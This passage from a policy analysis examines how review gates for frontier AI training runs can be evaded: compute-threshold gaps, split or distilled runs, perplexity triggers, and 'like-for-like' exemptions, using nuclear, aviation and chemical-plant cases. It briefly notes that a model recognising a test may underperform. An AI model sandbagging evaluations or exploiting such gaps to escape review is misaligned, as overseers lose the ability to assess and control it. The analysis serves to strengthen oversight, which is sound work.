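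The same model passes the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold about a sixth of the way through pretraining, so the presumption applies whether or not later stages are counted. Counting them would matter for a model about ten times smaller.

Small differences in drafting can make a cumulative rule ineffective. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, also mentioned fine-tuning, but Pistillo and Villalobos read it as counting fine-tuning only if the starting model had already exceeded 10²⁶ operations. The model in the example starts at 6 × 10²⁵, so the bill would not have covered it, even though it ends above the threshold.

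The one-third rule gives different results again if three companies do the three runs. The company that does the RL becomes a provider because it uses half as much compute as the original model took. The company that fine-tunes the result does not become a provider, because the 2 × 10²⁵ it uses is only 22% of the 9 × 10²⁵ used in the first two runs.

If the second company splits its RL into two modifications of 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP each, the first is 25% of the original compute, but the second is only 20% because the model's total now includes the first. A rule that compares each modification with the model before it therefore also has to specify when successive modifications are added together. A one-third threshold also allows larger modifications as models grow. For a model trained with 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a modifier could use almost 2 × 10²⁶ before reaching the threshold, which is enough to train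 a frontier model from scratch by California's measure.

### How much later training should count

A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations without specifying whether fine-tuning counted. A developer could have taken a model below the threshold and improved it with a great deal of further training instead of building a larger one. Pistillo and Villalobos, writing mainly about this order, still did not think a threshold should count all fine-tuning. Fine-tuning typically uses less than 1% as much compute as pretraining, and Hugging Face alone listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models, so they doubted that regulators could keep track of it all.

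They proposed to count later training only when it exceeds 15% of the original compute, whether in one run or several. The figure comes from published measurements of pretraining, in which a model's prediction error falls as compute grows. They estimated that ordinary variation in the error was about 1%, so a fall of about 2% would be a statistically significant improvement. With the exponent of 0.15 that they used, the necessary increase in compute is:

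0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

That is an increase of 14.4%, which they rounded up to 15%. At 10²⁶ FLOP, they estimate the extra training would cost more than $15 million, so the rule would affect only large organisations. In the example above, RL uses 50% of the original compute and the later fine-tune uses 33%, so both would count.

The derivation is clear, but it is based on pretraining, and the allowance would have exempted DeepSeek-R1-Zero's RL, at 3.75%. Pistillo and Villalobos cite a method that can greatly improve performance on some tasks with between 0.1% and 1%. A 15% allowance is reasonable for a regulator who has to watch thousands of small developers, but it is a poor exemption inside a frontier company, which already knows about all its runs.

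California and New York have no such allowance. A model trained with 9.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP that then received RL worth 3.75% would reach about 1.02 × 10²⁶ and become a frontier model, whereas the 15% rule would leave it uncovered. A lawyer could argue that a very small fine-tune is not among the "other material modifications" that count. A cumulative rule without an allowance still covers a modest RL run only when the model is already close to the threshold, so a model at half the threshold could change just as much and remain uncovered.

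### What a cumulative total leaves out

Adding up the compute from every run works when a single model is trained over a sequence of runs. It works less well when a student model learns from a teacher model, because the student can gain abilities that took far more compute to develop in the teacher than the student uses.

Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes the first version of the law, which covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. The amendment removed that clause, which brought the definition into line with California's. Under the present wording, a distilled model seems to have its own "original training run", and its total does not include the compute used to train the frontier model.

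Pistillo and Villalobos suggest allowing for a compute saving of up to about ten times when a developer reuses a model in this way. A student trained with 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP could then count as 1.1 × 10²⁶. But the saving in their examples ranges from about two and a half times to fifty, mostly for models that are small by current standards, and they acknowledge that the experiments were not designed to measure it. New York's abandoned clause was simpler, since it only required knowing which model was the teacher and what the student cost. That approach is probably the better one for an internal gate.

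Synthetic data, text that a model writes for another model to learn from, raises the same difficulty. The EU's preamble counts the computing used to generate it. But at about two operations per parameter for each token, a teacher model with 5 × 10¹¹ parameters would need only 10²⁴ FLOP to write a trillion tokens, or 1% of the Californian threshold. The count would leave out nearly all the computing used to develop the teacher.

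It seems more sensible to record the teacher in the run lineage and have a reviewer judge how much the student depends on it. If a regulator instead added all of the teacher's training compute to the student's total, a small model that learned from a few pages of a large model's text would have an enormous total. So would nearly every model trained on recent web pages, because those pages include text written by large models.

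Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* relays an unconfirmed claim by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis that Anthropic trained a large model, Claude 3.5 Opus, but did not release it. According to SemiAnalysis, Anthropic used it to generate training data for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet and to help score that model's outputs. The larger model was expensive to run, so Anthropic had a good commercial reason to do this, regardless of regulation. A law that requires a public report only on release would give outsiders little information about such a model.

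The compute total for a merged model depends on how the developer counts it. Suppose a developer makes five RL specialists from a base model of 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, spends 10²⁵ FLOP on each, and averages their weights. Counting only one branch gives 7 × 10²⁵. Adding the totals of all five specialists gives 3.5 × 10²⁶, but this counts the pretraining five times. Counting every computation once gives 1.1 × 10²⁶. The last method makes the most sense, since all the specialists contributed to the result and the developer pretrained the base only once. The California and New York definitions do not mention merging, so two honest developers could report totals on opposite sides of the threshold.

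A developer can also enlarge a trained model and continue training it, a technique called model expansion. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this saves between 20% and 76% of the compute needed to train the larger model from scratch. They suggest that regulators adjust for the saving, though this again requires a reliable conversion factor.

Compute used after training is even harder to include in a threshold. Many current models improve their answers by generating long chains of reasoning first. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual optimal compute per answer can replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. Within limits, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP might then perform like one trained with 10²⁶. They recommend that thresholds account for this.

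A training gate cannot account for inference compute by simply adding it to the training total. The weights are the same however long a user lets the model think, and the developer may not know in advance how long that will be. Reviewers could instead require tests with the most compute anyone is likely to give the model. They would then consider inference compute when assessing the evidence, where there is more room for judgement, rather than when applying the compute threshold.

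Training compute also no longer rises reliably with each new model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than its predecessor. Researchers had found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance, and companies didn't have enough processors for a much larger run. A rule based on pretraining compute would have ranked GPT-5 below its predecessor.

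### Rules against avoidance

Legislators in other fields have long dealt with people who arrange their affairs to stay below a threshold, and two of their solutions suit training runs quite well.

In the United States, companies planning a sufficiently large merger must notify the government before they complete it. Under a federal rule, 16 CFR 801.90, the authorities disregard any transaction or other device used to avoid notification and look at the substance of the deal instead. A similar rule for AI would treat a training run that a team had divided to avoid review as a single run.

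A rule of this kind can cover arrangements that its drafters did not foresee, which no list of counted activities can do. But it depends on the developer's purpose, and there are good technical reasons to train a model in stages. An investigator would therefore need evidence beyond the sequence of runs, such as messages or an original plan for one large job. The rule would probably discourage people mainly from writing such messages, and only occasionally from considering evasion at all.

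European environmental law offers a test for divided projects that does not require proof of bad faith. In *Commission v Ireland* (C-392/96), decided in 1999, the EU's Court of Justice considered Irish rules that required environmental assessments for certain projects only above a given size. The court objected that these thresholds ignored the cumulative effect of projects, so many small ones could escape assessment even though together they were likely to affect the environment significantly.

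This approach works better as the main rule for training, because most splitting of runs involves no bad faith. A team finishes a model, finds that it could be better at some task, and trains it a little more. This adds the same amount to the total compute whether or not anyone had the threshold in mind.

Deciding which pieces of training belong to the same run is hard. Lineage, meaning which checkpoint each piece started from, is usually a better guide than timing, since a developer can store a checkpoint for a year before resuming training from it. The company's organisation chart is a worse guide than either. The California Legislature seems to have recognised this problem for revenue. SB 53 adds affiliates' revenue to the developer's when deciding whether the developer is large, but its compute rule refers only to "the developer". Naming affiliates there as well would leave less room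 for dispute if one subsidiary trained a model and another fine-tuned it.

Neither remedy removes the incentive to stay just below a fixed threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos quote the legal scholar Sandra Wachter, who warned that the EU's threshold "incentivizes providers to optimize models to fall under the threshold" without necessarily making them less dangerous. Auditors can look for an unusual number of runs just below the threshold, but a developer may also stop there for lack of processors or money.

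### Triggers that measure the model

The problems of counting arise because compute is an input, while people care about what the resulting model can do. A capability trigger measures that instead. OpenAI's Critical rule is one example, but it depends on elaborate tests of particular dangers. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using perplexity, a much simpler measure, to help set common limits for the industry.

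Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text it has not seen. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the score depends on the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. With n tokens in the test text, and p₁ to pₙ as the probabilities the model gave to the correct ones, the formulas are:

log-perplexity = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

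perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

If a model gave two successive tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/4, its log-perplexity would be about 1.04 and its perplexity about 2.8. On average, it would be as uncertain as if choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens. A lower score means better predictions.

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki published scores the company had kept private. On the main test text, taken from OpenAI's internal code, log-perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, though he does not know what they will be. He would base the industry's shared limit partly on this score and keep the limit in place until monitoring of AI behaviour reached a specific milestone.

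A trigger of this kind would solve several of the problems above. Dividing pretraining into ten jobs would not change the final model's score. A method that reached the same quality with a tenth of the compute could stay under a fixed FLOP threshold, which is a serious weakness of such thresholds, but it would still set off this trigger. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi quotes Tenobrus, a METR employee writing in a personal capacity, who considered perplexity much better than compute alone for this reason but doubted that it was exactly the right measure.

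A score-based trigger could even work before a run begins, because a developer can forecast the score fairly well from the planned pretraining compute and send the run for review if the forecast exceeds the limit. As Pachocki concedes, nobody can forecast the resulting abilities nearly as well. But the trigger only has to identify runs that deserve review, and uncertainty about what a model will be able to do is a good reason to review its training run.

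The most serious weakness is that perplexity measures pretraining. Pachocki himself acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning makes models far more capable without lowering their perplexity. thezvi notes that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. A trigger set just below GPT-4's score might have missed nearly all the progress OpenAI made in that time. In the worked example, the RL and the later fine-tune together account for 45% of the compute, and perplexity would be a poor measure of their effects. A developer could also move work from pretraining to RL and get a more capable model with the same score.

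Log-perplexity is also hard to compare across developers because it is an average per token, and developers divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total error of 800. The model that divides the passage into 1,000 tokens scores 0.80, while the one that divides it into 800 longer tokens scores 1.00. These figures are invented, but the difference is about as large as OpenAI's whole improvement from GPT-3.5 to the models that alarmed it. Averaging over characters instead of tokens would remove most of this effect.

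The choice of test text would remain a problem, since a model trained mainly on code will do well on OpenAI's codebase and perhaps less well on novels. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief does not consider different laboratories' scores directly comparable. Google DeepMind researchers objected that a low score does not prove a model accurate, but this matters less here because an inaccurate model can still be dangerous enough to review.

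A shared perplexity limit would also reverse the usual incentive. Developers normally want a low perplexity, and they avoid testing a model on text it has memorised because that would make the model look better than it is. Under a shared limit, a company close to the limit would want its model to look worse. It could choose an unsuitable test text or report an earlier checkpoint without giving a false number. An independent verifier would have to choose the text, keep it secret, fix the unit and decide which checkpoint to test. *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (International Business Times, 2026) cites a Reuters report that who would act as verifier is still undecided.

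No model can reach a log-perplexity of zero, because some of what people write is unpredictable, and nobody knows how low the score can go. Pachocki expects that as models approach this minimum, smaller improvements in the score will correspond to larger leaps in intelligence. A single good idea could then be enough to take a model past a limit that had looked distant.

Broader tests avoid some of these difficulties. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* recommends that government measure models with a score that combines many benchmarks, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index. The proposal would include private benchmarks to make gaming harder and could give third parties access to unreleased models. Such a score could capture gains from RL that perplexity misses. But like other capability triggers, it takes effect late, and a model that recognises a test may perform below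 its ability.

Vague wording can weaken a capability trigger as well as a label. The forum post *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations* criticises an OpenAI trigger that depends on how much AI speeds up "generational improvement" over "several months", because neither phrase has an operational definition and a great deal of progress could occur before the trigger took effect. Even the best-measured part of the trend is uncertain. The post cites an Epoch estimate of the pace of pretraining efficiency gains, which ranges from 4.5 to 14.3 months.

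A developer designing its own gate would probably do better to require a review when either compute or capability crosses its limit. The compute figure is available before the run and is fairly easy to check against processor records. Capability tests can then catch a distilled student model or a small RL run that stayed under the compute limit. However, a low capability score should not exempt a run over the compute limit from review, because the developer would then have a reason to look for a test the model fails.

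## Changes classed as routine or like-for-like

Many approval rules depend on how a change compares with what was already approved, rather than on size. Once a regulator has approved a plant or an aircraft, the owner usually needs no new permission for a change that alters nothing important. A like-for-like change is a replacement said to match the original specification and therefore exempt from review. Without such an exemption, a power station would need official approval to replace a worn valve.

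No replacement is identical to the original, though. Someone has to decide which differences matter, and must do so before the review that might have revealed them. The best-documented example comes from nuclear power, and it is less clear-cut than its reputation suggests.

### How a reactor owner decides whether to ask

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses a reactor based partly on its final safety analysis report, which describes the plant and the calculations that show it to be safe. The rule 10 CFR 50.59 lets the owner change the plant, within limits, without the NRC's prior approval. Beyond those limits, the owner needs a licence amendment, and NRC staff examine the safety of the change before it happens.

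The current text, eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, requires an amendment if the change affects the technical specifications, which are operating limits written into the licence. It also requires one if the change would do any of eight things:

1. increase the frequency of an accident already analysed by more than a minimal amount
2. increase the likelihood that equipment important to safety malfunctions, again by more than a minimal amount
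3. make the consequences of an analysed accident more than minimally worse
4. make the consequences of an equipment malfunction more than minimally worse
5. create the possibility of a new type of accident
6. create the possibility of a malfunction with a new kind of result
7. exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material
8. depart from a calculation method that the safety report relies on

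Under the nuclear industry's own guidance, which the NRC has endorsed, owners should screen each change before applying the eight criteria. If they find no adverse effect on the plant's safety functions or on the analyses behind them, they do not need to evaluate the change further. Otherwise, their staff write an evaluation against the criteria, keep it on file and send the NRC a summary at least every two years.

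The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC Oversight of Licensee's Use of 10 CFR 50.59 Process* (2014) reports that each reactor unit goes through about 475 screenings a year but only about five evaluations. Nearly all changes are therefore decided at screening, even though it leaves the weaker record. The rule requires written reasons for an evaluation, but NRC staff told the Inspector General that it does not require any documentation of the screening. The industry guidance only advises owners to record their reasons in as much detail as the safety significance deserves.

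The rule also treats the safety report as including changes the owner has already made under the same exemption, so each new change is compared with the plant as last altered. A series of minimal increases could in principle pass one at a time, much as successive modifications can under the EU's one-third rule for AI models.

### The steam generators at San Onofre

Southern California Edison, which ran the San Onofre nuclear plant, needed new steam generators for two reactors. In a steam generator, hot water from the reactor flows through thousands of thin tubes and boils the water around them. The tube walls also keep radioactive water out of the steam that drives the turbines.

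As early as 2006, the utility told the NRC that it would replace the generators under 10 CFR 50.59, without a license amendment. The new generators had the same height and upper diameter as the old ones, but each had 9,727 tubes instead of 9,350 and weighed 23.6 tons more. The tubes were made of a different alloy, which resists corrosion better but conducts heat less well, so the manufacturer, Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, increased their area by 11%.

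When the utility screened the change, it found effects that needed an evaluation, but the evaluation its staff wrote covered only three changes to calculation methods. The staff marked the first seven criteria "N/A", answered "no" to the eighth, and concluded that the plant did not need an amendment.

That answer depended largely on small distinctions within the rule. An owner may alter an element of an approved calculation method if the results stay conservative or essentially the same. It may switch to another method only if the NRC has approved that method "for the intended application". The utility had replaced one computer program for stress analysis with another and classed this as altering an element. NRC inspectors later decided that the utility had switched methods, so it should have shown that the NRC had approved the new program for this use.

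They still closed the matter as a minor violation because the NRC had accepted the program at other plants "in similar applications". The Inspector General objected that the rule does not use the word "similar". Regulators as well as owners can therefore widen an exemption slightly when they apply it.

The Inspector General also found at least 14 method changes that appeared to be missing from the screening. An experienced inspector thought that at least 15 of the 41 computer codes in one chapter of the safety report should have been screened. NRC headquarters replied that some might not have needed evaluation, and that it no longer had enough information to tell. It probably could have told with a better record of the screening.

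The NRC had a chance to notice in 2009, when a three-person team inspected a sample of the plant's changes that included this one. The inspector assigned to the generators had joined the agency straight from college and was on roughly his second inspection of this type. He spent two or three days on the package and found nothing wrong. Experts who read the package for the Inspector General found many unsupported general claims, such as that the new materials were "a vast improvement". One thought the inspection was allowed too few hours for a good review.

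### What went wrong with the tubes

On 31 January 2012, one of the new generators in the second reactor, Unit 3, began to leak, about 11 months after they were installed. The leak reached about 82 gallons a day, within the plant's limit of 150, and the operators shut the reactor down safely. Eight tubes then failed pressure tests. In June 2013, the utility announced that it would close both reactors permanently. It had expected the replacement project to cost about $680 million.

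Mitsubishi Heavy Industries' *Root Cause Analysis Report for tube wear* attributes the wear to neighbouring tubes striking each other. Near the top of the generator, where the tubes bend into a U, the fluid around them was mostly steam, which damps vibration less than water does. Metal bars between the tubes were meant to hold them still. The designers had made the gaps between tubes and bars as small as possible, as the industry then recommended, but the bars pressed too lightly to stop the tubes from swinging in the plane of the bend.

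According to Mitsubishi, nobody had seen this kind of vibration in such a generator before. Under Japanese engineering guidance, designers did not need to consider it if they had controlled vibration in the other direction.

Tube wear was worse in Unit 3 because Mitsubishi had made that unit's generators more precisely. The more uniform parts pressed against the tubes with about half as much force as in Unit 2. About 160 tubes in each Unit 3 generator wore against their neighbours, compared with two tubes in all of Unit 2, which had run for about twice as long. The NRC found no significant differences between the design requirements for the two units, so even a true like-for-like comparison of their specifications would have missed the difference in manufacturing precision.

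A computer model also underestimated how fast the steam would flow. The NRC's inspection report (2013) noted that the utility's staff had questioned the model's results many times but ultimately accepted the design. Mitsubishi's consultants had also raised concerns about the model, and the company had not rigorously evaluated all of those concerns.

### Did the utility avoid a review?

In a statement published by the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee, Senator Barbara Boxer accused the utility of misleading the public and regulators to avoid a full safety review and a public hearing. She cited a 2004 letter in which the utility told Mitsubishi that the steam generators would be among the largest ever built and would require "a new design". She considered this incompatible with a simple like-for-like replacement.

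PBS SoCal's *SoCal Edison Responds to Boxer's Charges on San Onofre* reports the utility's reply that it had never certified the generators as like-for-like and had used the wider rule on changes, tests and experiments. Utility Dive likewise reports that the NRC and the utility read the rule as also covering replacements of similar design. The utility was right on this point, since the text of the rule concerns effects on safety and does not require identical parts. Southern California Edison (2013) itself released the letter and presented it as proof that it had supervised its supplier responsibly.

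The utility had stated in the design specification that it intended to justify the generators under 10 CFR 50.59, and according to Mitsubishi's analysis, this constrained the design. When the engineers saw that the proportion of steam was unusually high, they considered several changes to reduce it, including removing a support plate. They rejected all of them, partly because such changes "could impede the ability to justify" the design under the rule.

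The Los Angeles Times' *Edison rejects Sen. Boxer’s claim about San Onofre generators* reports that Boxer and Representative Edward Markey concluded that the companies had rejected safety improvements to avoid an amendment. The utility denied that either company had known of serious problems when the generators were installed, and pointed out that Mitsubishi had guaranteed them for 20 years. In a later statement, Southern California Edison (2013) denied sacrificing safety for licensing reasons. Mitsubishi also gave other reasons for rejecting the changes, and doubted that any feasible change would have reduced the steam enough to prevent the wear.

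The NRC's investigators did not substantiate an allegation that an employee had deliberately withheld information, and a technical review found no specific indications of wrongdoing. In the *Revised Director's Decision Under 10 CFR 2.206* of October 2015, NRC staff concluded that the utility's decision not to seek an amendment was consistent with the rule. They attributed the leak to a failure to verify the design, a step the utility should have taken before considering the exemption.

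Officials disagreed about whether an amendment would have helped. A former head of the NRC's regional office told the Inspector General that the generators were "basically unlicensable". The design allowed steam to make up 95% of the flow by volume, while no other plant exceeded 90%, and he thought licensing reviewers would certainly have questioned that. A former director of reactor regulation replied that the rule determines who must approve a change and cannot stop a company from buying bad equipment. By then, 53 plants had replaced their steam generators under the rule, and only six had done so after an amendment.

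The former regional head's argument seems plausible, but reviewers who asked about the steam would still have been dealing with an industry that did not expect this vibration. They might have obtained a safer design without fully knowing why it was safer. San Onofre is therefore weak evidence of deliberate relabelling. It is better evidence that an exemption can influence a design long before anyone fills in the form, because engineers learn which improvements would trigger a review.

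### A new function described as an old one

Boeing's 737 MAX offers much clearer evidence that people chose a label for its regulatory effect. The MAX was a new version of an aircraft that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had first certified in the 1960s. When the FAA reviews a new version, it concentrates on what has changed, and pilots of the older version need training only in the differences. Boeing wanted those differences to be small enough that pilots would not need simulator training, which is expensive for airlines.

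The MAX had new software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilot by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. Earlier 737s already had a function called Speed Trim that moved the stabiliser automatically. A 2020 report on the aircraft by the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure describes the notes of a 2013 Boeing meeting. Employees worried that presenting MCAS as a new function could mean more certification work and more training, so they proposed describing it outside the company as an addition to Speed Trim and keeping the name MCAS internally. A Boeing employee authorised to act on the FAA's behalf agreed.

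The description had some technical basis, since both functions moved the aircraft's stabiliser. But the danger depended on when MCAS acted, how far it moved the stabiliser and which sensors it used. Boeing later extended MCAS to flight at lower speeds and let it move the stabiliser about four times as far each time it activated. It acted on a reading from a single sensor. The FAA staff who decided on pilot training did not assess this more powerful version, and the pilots' manual did not explain it.

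Faulty sensor readings activated MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. Boeing had also underestimated how dangerous a malfunction would be, so the way the change was classified was not the only cause.

The committee concluded that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA, airlines and pilots. In a 2021 settlement with federal prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived FAA staff about MCAS, although a jury later acquitted the only one who stood trial. The 2013 notes are unusually direct evidence, because people who choose a label for its convenience seldom write down their reason.

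### Work that nobody recorded

A change can also escape review because no one classifies it. On 5 January 2024, a door plug blew out of the side of a Boeing 737-9 as Alaska Airlines flight 1282 climbed away from Portland, Oregon. A door plug is a panel that fills an opening in the fuselage where some airlines have an extra exit. Everyone on board survived.

Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug in September 2023 so that a supplier's employees could repair damaged rivets beside it. They had to remove four bolts that stop the plug from sliding upwards out of its fittings. Boeing's procedure required a removal record for such work, which would have led to an inspection after the parts were put back, but nobody created the record. The plug was closed without its bolts, and no open record showed that an inspection was still due.

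In its 2025 final report, the National Transportation Safety Board blamed Boeing for failing to give its workers adequate training, guidance and oversight in the removal procedure, and also criticised the FAA's surveillance. The board did not establish who had left out the bolts, and it treated the missing record as a failure of the system rather than a scheme to avoid inspection. Someone repairing rivets can easily think of the plug as a door that had to be opened for a while, but the inspection depended on that person recognising the work as a removal and starting the paperwork.

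A gate for training runs could fail in the same way if it relies on a researcher to open a review file. A researcher who doesn't open one can bypass the gate without giving a false answer, because they are never asked any questions.

### Replacement in kind

American chemical plants have the most explicit like-for-like exemption. The process safety rule of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires a written management-of-change procedure for alterations to hazardous processes, including temporary ones. Before a change, the employer must consider its technical basis and its effects on safety, and must specify who can authorise it. The rule exempts any "replacement in kind", which OSHA defines as "a replacement which satisfies the design specification".

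This definition sensibly allows the new part to differ from the old one, but it makes the exemption only as reliable as the specification and the check against it. A dangerous part can meet a specification that omits an important property. Even with a complete specification, workers can install the wrong part and sincerely consider it a replacement in kind if nobody checks it.

A fire at BP's Texas City refinery in July 2005 illustrates the second problem. During maintenance, contractors had removed several pipe elbows for cleaning. The elbows had the same shape and dimensions, but one was carbon steel and the others were an alloy that could withstand hot hydrogen. The workers unknowingly swapped two of them when reinstalling them, and the carbon steel elbow failed some months later. The US Chemical Safety Board found that BP had not told the contractor about the difference in materials or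 required the workers to mark the elbows. Nobody had tried to avoid a management-of-change review, because nobody knew the elbows had been swapped.

### The same labels in AI training

No public inquiry has traced an accident to an AI training run that a developer wrongly classed as like-for-like. The comparison with training is therefore an analogy, and it fits some cases better than others.

A restart is the best candidate for exemption. If a processor fails and the team resumes from the last checkpoint with the same data, code and settings, the run is still the one the reviewers approved. But a team might also say it is "continuing" a run when it trains for another trillion tokens or switches from text to agent transcripts. The file name and code may stay the same even though the resulting model is one the reviewers never considered.

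An unchanged recipe is even more ambiguous. Developers often use "recipe" to mean the training method and its settings, but not the data. In RL, however, the environment determines much of what the model learns to do, as with the K2 Team's five specialists. Suppose a developer had approval to train a model on mathematics problems, then used the same method in an environment where the model could run programs on a network. If the review form covered only changes to the method, the second run would be classed as routine. This resembles the argument for MCAS, in which a shared mechanism hid a difference in what the system could do.

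Version numbers are even weaker evidence that a change is minor, because marketing departments help choose them. GPT-6.1 Astra, the model whose release OpenAI cancelled, sounds like a small revision of GPT-6 Astra. Nothing suggests that OpenAI used the number to avoid a review, but a rule that exempted minor versions would have exempted this model.

The analogy is imperfect. Engineers can usually measure whether a pipe has the right wall thickness, but nobody can determine a model's future behaviour from its training settings. San Onofre is a partial exception on the engineering side, since two units with the same design requirements behaved very differently. Other checks are easier in AI development. A developer can compare two configuration files automatically in seconds, which is much easier than identifying the alloy in a pipe elbow. It can also return to an earlier checkpoint if the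 result is bad, though this does not undo anything the model did during training.

### Writing down why a run is exempt

The simplest remedy is to require a short written screening for every exempt run. It should name the approved run used for comparison, list the differences and explain why each does not matter. Such a record would have helped the NRC answer the Inspector General's questions about San Onofre's missing methods.

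The time screening takes depends on the number of runs. At half an hour each, the 475 annual screenings for one reactor unit would take about 240 hours, or six working weeks. A developer with many thousands of small experiments would need software to fill in most of the record, so that researchers had to explain only the differences.

A written justification needs to make claims that another person can check. The San Onofre package was long, but the experts who criticised it complained about assertions without evidence. "The new environment has the same tools and no network access" is better than "the new environment is similar" because another person can check it.

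The comparison also needs an accurate baseline. NRC regional staff noticed that San Onofre's safety report was missing many changes made to its steam generators over 25 years. An AI developer could avoid this problem by keeping a run lineage that records every approved change, so that a team cannot compare its run with an outdated description.

### Exempting only what is on a list

A stricter rule would replace the general question "Is this run like the last one?" with a list of properties that must all stay within stated limits. The following list illustrates what a developer might use and is not an existing standard.

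| Property | The run can be exempt if | The run needs review if |
|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | It is the one the reviewers approved | It is any other, including a merged model |
| Training data | The sources are the same | There is a new source or a new teacher model |
| RL environments and scoring | The versions are the same | The tasks or the scoring have changed |
| Tools and network access | They are the same or more restricted | The model gains any access |
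| Training method | The code and settings are the same | The objective or algorithm has changed |
| Total compute | The lineage stays within the approved total | The lineage exceeds it |
| Monitoring | It is the same or stricter | Any part of it is weaker |

A run would have to satisfy every row. Product names, version numbers and the team's view of whether the work is routine would not affect the result. Software can read most of the properties in the table from the job itself, so teams would have less room to relabel runs.

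Its main drawback is that many harmless runs will fail on one row, for example because somebody has removed duplicate documents from the data and the software counts the cleaned file as a new source. The developer must also keep the list up to date. No list can include a property whose importance nobody has recognised, as the designers at San Onofre discovered with the force between tubes and bars. Some testing after exempt runs is therefore worthwhile, even when every listed property matches.

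A developer could skip the comparison for the largest changes and always require approval. The former head of the NRC's regional office suggested excluding some major components from 10 CFR 50.59, so that the owner would always need a license amendment. The NRC did not go that far. Its review of the lessons from San Onofre led to 17 actions to improve tools that it described as already effective (NRC, 2015). These included better assurance that plants comply with the rule.

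An AI developer could similarly require a full review for every RL run on its most capable model, even if the recipe is familiar. This would delay some routine work but would remove the incentive to class runs as routine.

### Sending doubtful cases to review

A list of which runs are exempt and which need review will not cover every case. A default rule settles the remaining cases by requiring review unless the team can show that the exemption applies. Under this rule, the missing information at San Onofre would have counted against the exemption in 2009 instead of leaving the question open years later.

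Sending more changes to full evaluation could overload reviewers. If a reactor owner fully evaluated 10% of its screened changes instead of about 1%, the number of full evaluations would rise from about five a year to nearly 50. Without more staff, each change would get less attention. A former NRC official recalled that inspections of steam generator replacements were "a huge deal" at first and became routine over time. A developer could limit the problem with a quick first review, perhaps by one independent engineer within a day, and reserve the full board for cases that remain doubtful.

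A default also gives engineers a stronger reason to design around the gate. The screening form could therefore ask whether the team rejected any safer option because it would have needed review. People may not answer honestly, but the question would at least have brought out the constraint that Mitsubishi described only after the leak. If teams keep answering yes, the review is probably too slow or the exemption's boundary is in the wrong place.

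### Approving a set of changes in advance

Medical regulators can avoid repeated reviews by approving planned changes in advance, so no one has to class each change as routine. Developers of machine-learning medical software often want to retrain it as new data arrive. Under a US law passed in 2022, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The manufacturer may then make the changes described in the plan without a new application for each one.

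In its final guidance on AI-enabled devices, published in December 2024, the FDA recommended that a plan have three parts. The first describes the intended modifications specifically enough for someone to verify them. The second is a protocol for making and testing them, including the data, the retraining method and the results the new version must achieve. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the manufacturer will control the risks. A change outside the plan is subject to the ordinary rules and may need a new application.

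This differs from a like-for-like exemption because the regulator sees the proposed changes and agrees on their limits before they happen. The manufacturer has to show that the new version differs from the old one only in ways the FDA has already considered, rather than claim that the two are the same.

An AI developer could apply the same idea to a series of RL runs. Reviewers might approve up to ten runs on new mathematics problems, with no additional tools and a fixed total amount of compute. After each run, the team would test for dangerous capabilities and deception, and it would have to stop if any result exceeded an agreed limit. A new coding environment would fall outside the plan, even if the team used the same training code.

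Such a plan takes longer to write and review than approval for one run, so it saves time only when a developer expects many similar changes. The reviewers must also judge models that do not exist yet. That is reasonable for a diagnostic program with one intended use and a measurable error rate, but harder for a general model that may acquire abilities nobody planned. A plan for frontier training should therefore cover few runs and expire early, even though it will then save less time.

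## Temporary, experimental and research labels

Some exemptions depend on how long the work will last or what it is for. These are much harder to check than like-for-like claims, which a reviewer can check by comparing the new part with the old one. For example, a chemical plant may fit a temporary pipe with fewer checks than a permanent one, and an AI developer may let a research model skip tests that it requires for a product.

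Such exemptions are reasonable because a fault has less time to cause harm in a week than in ten years, and research would be very slow if every experiment had to meet the standard for a finished product. But duration and purpose both concern the future, so reviewers often have only the applicant's own statement to go on, and even an honest applicant may later change plans. Temporary work also tends to stay, because removing something that seems to work takes time and money, while leaving it in place requires no immediate effort or spending.

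### A temporary pipe at Flixborough

The Nypro works at Flixborough, in the east of England, made a raw material for nylon. Hot cyclohexane, a flammable liquid, flowed under pressure through six reactors in a row. In March 1974, staff found a long crack in the fifth reactor. They removed that reactor and connected the fourth to the sixth with a temporary bypass pipe so that production could continue.

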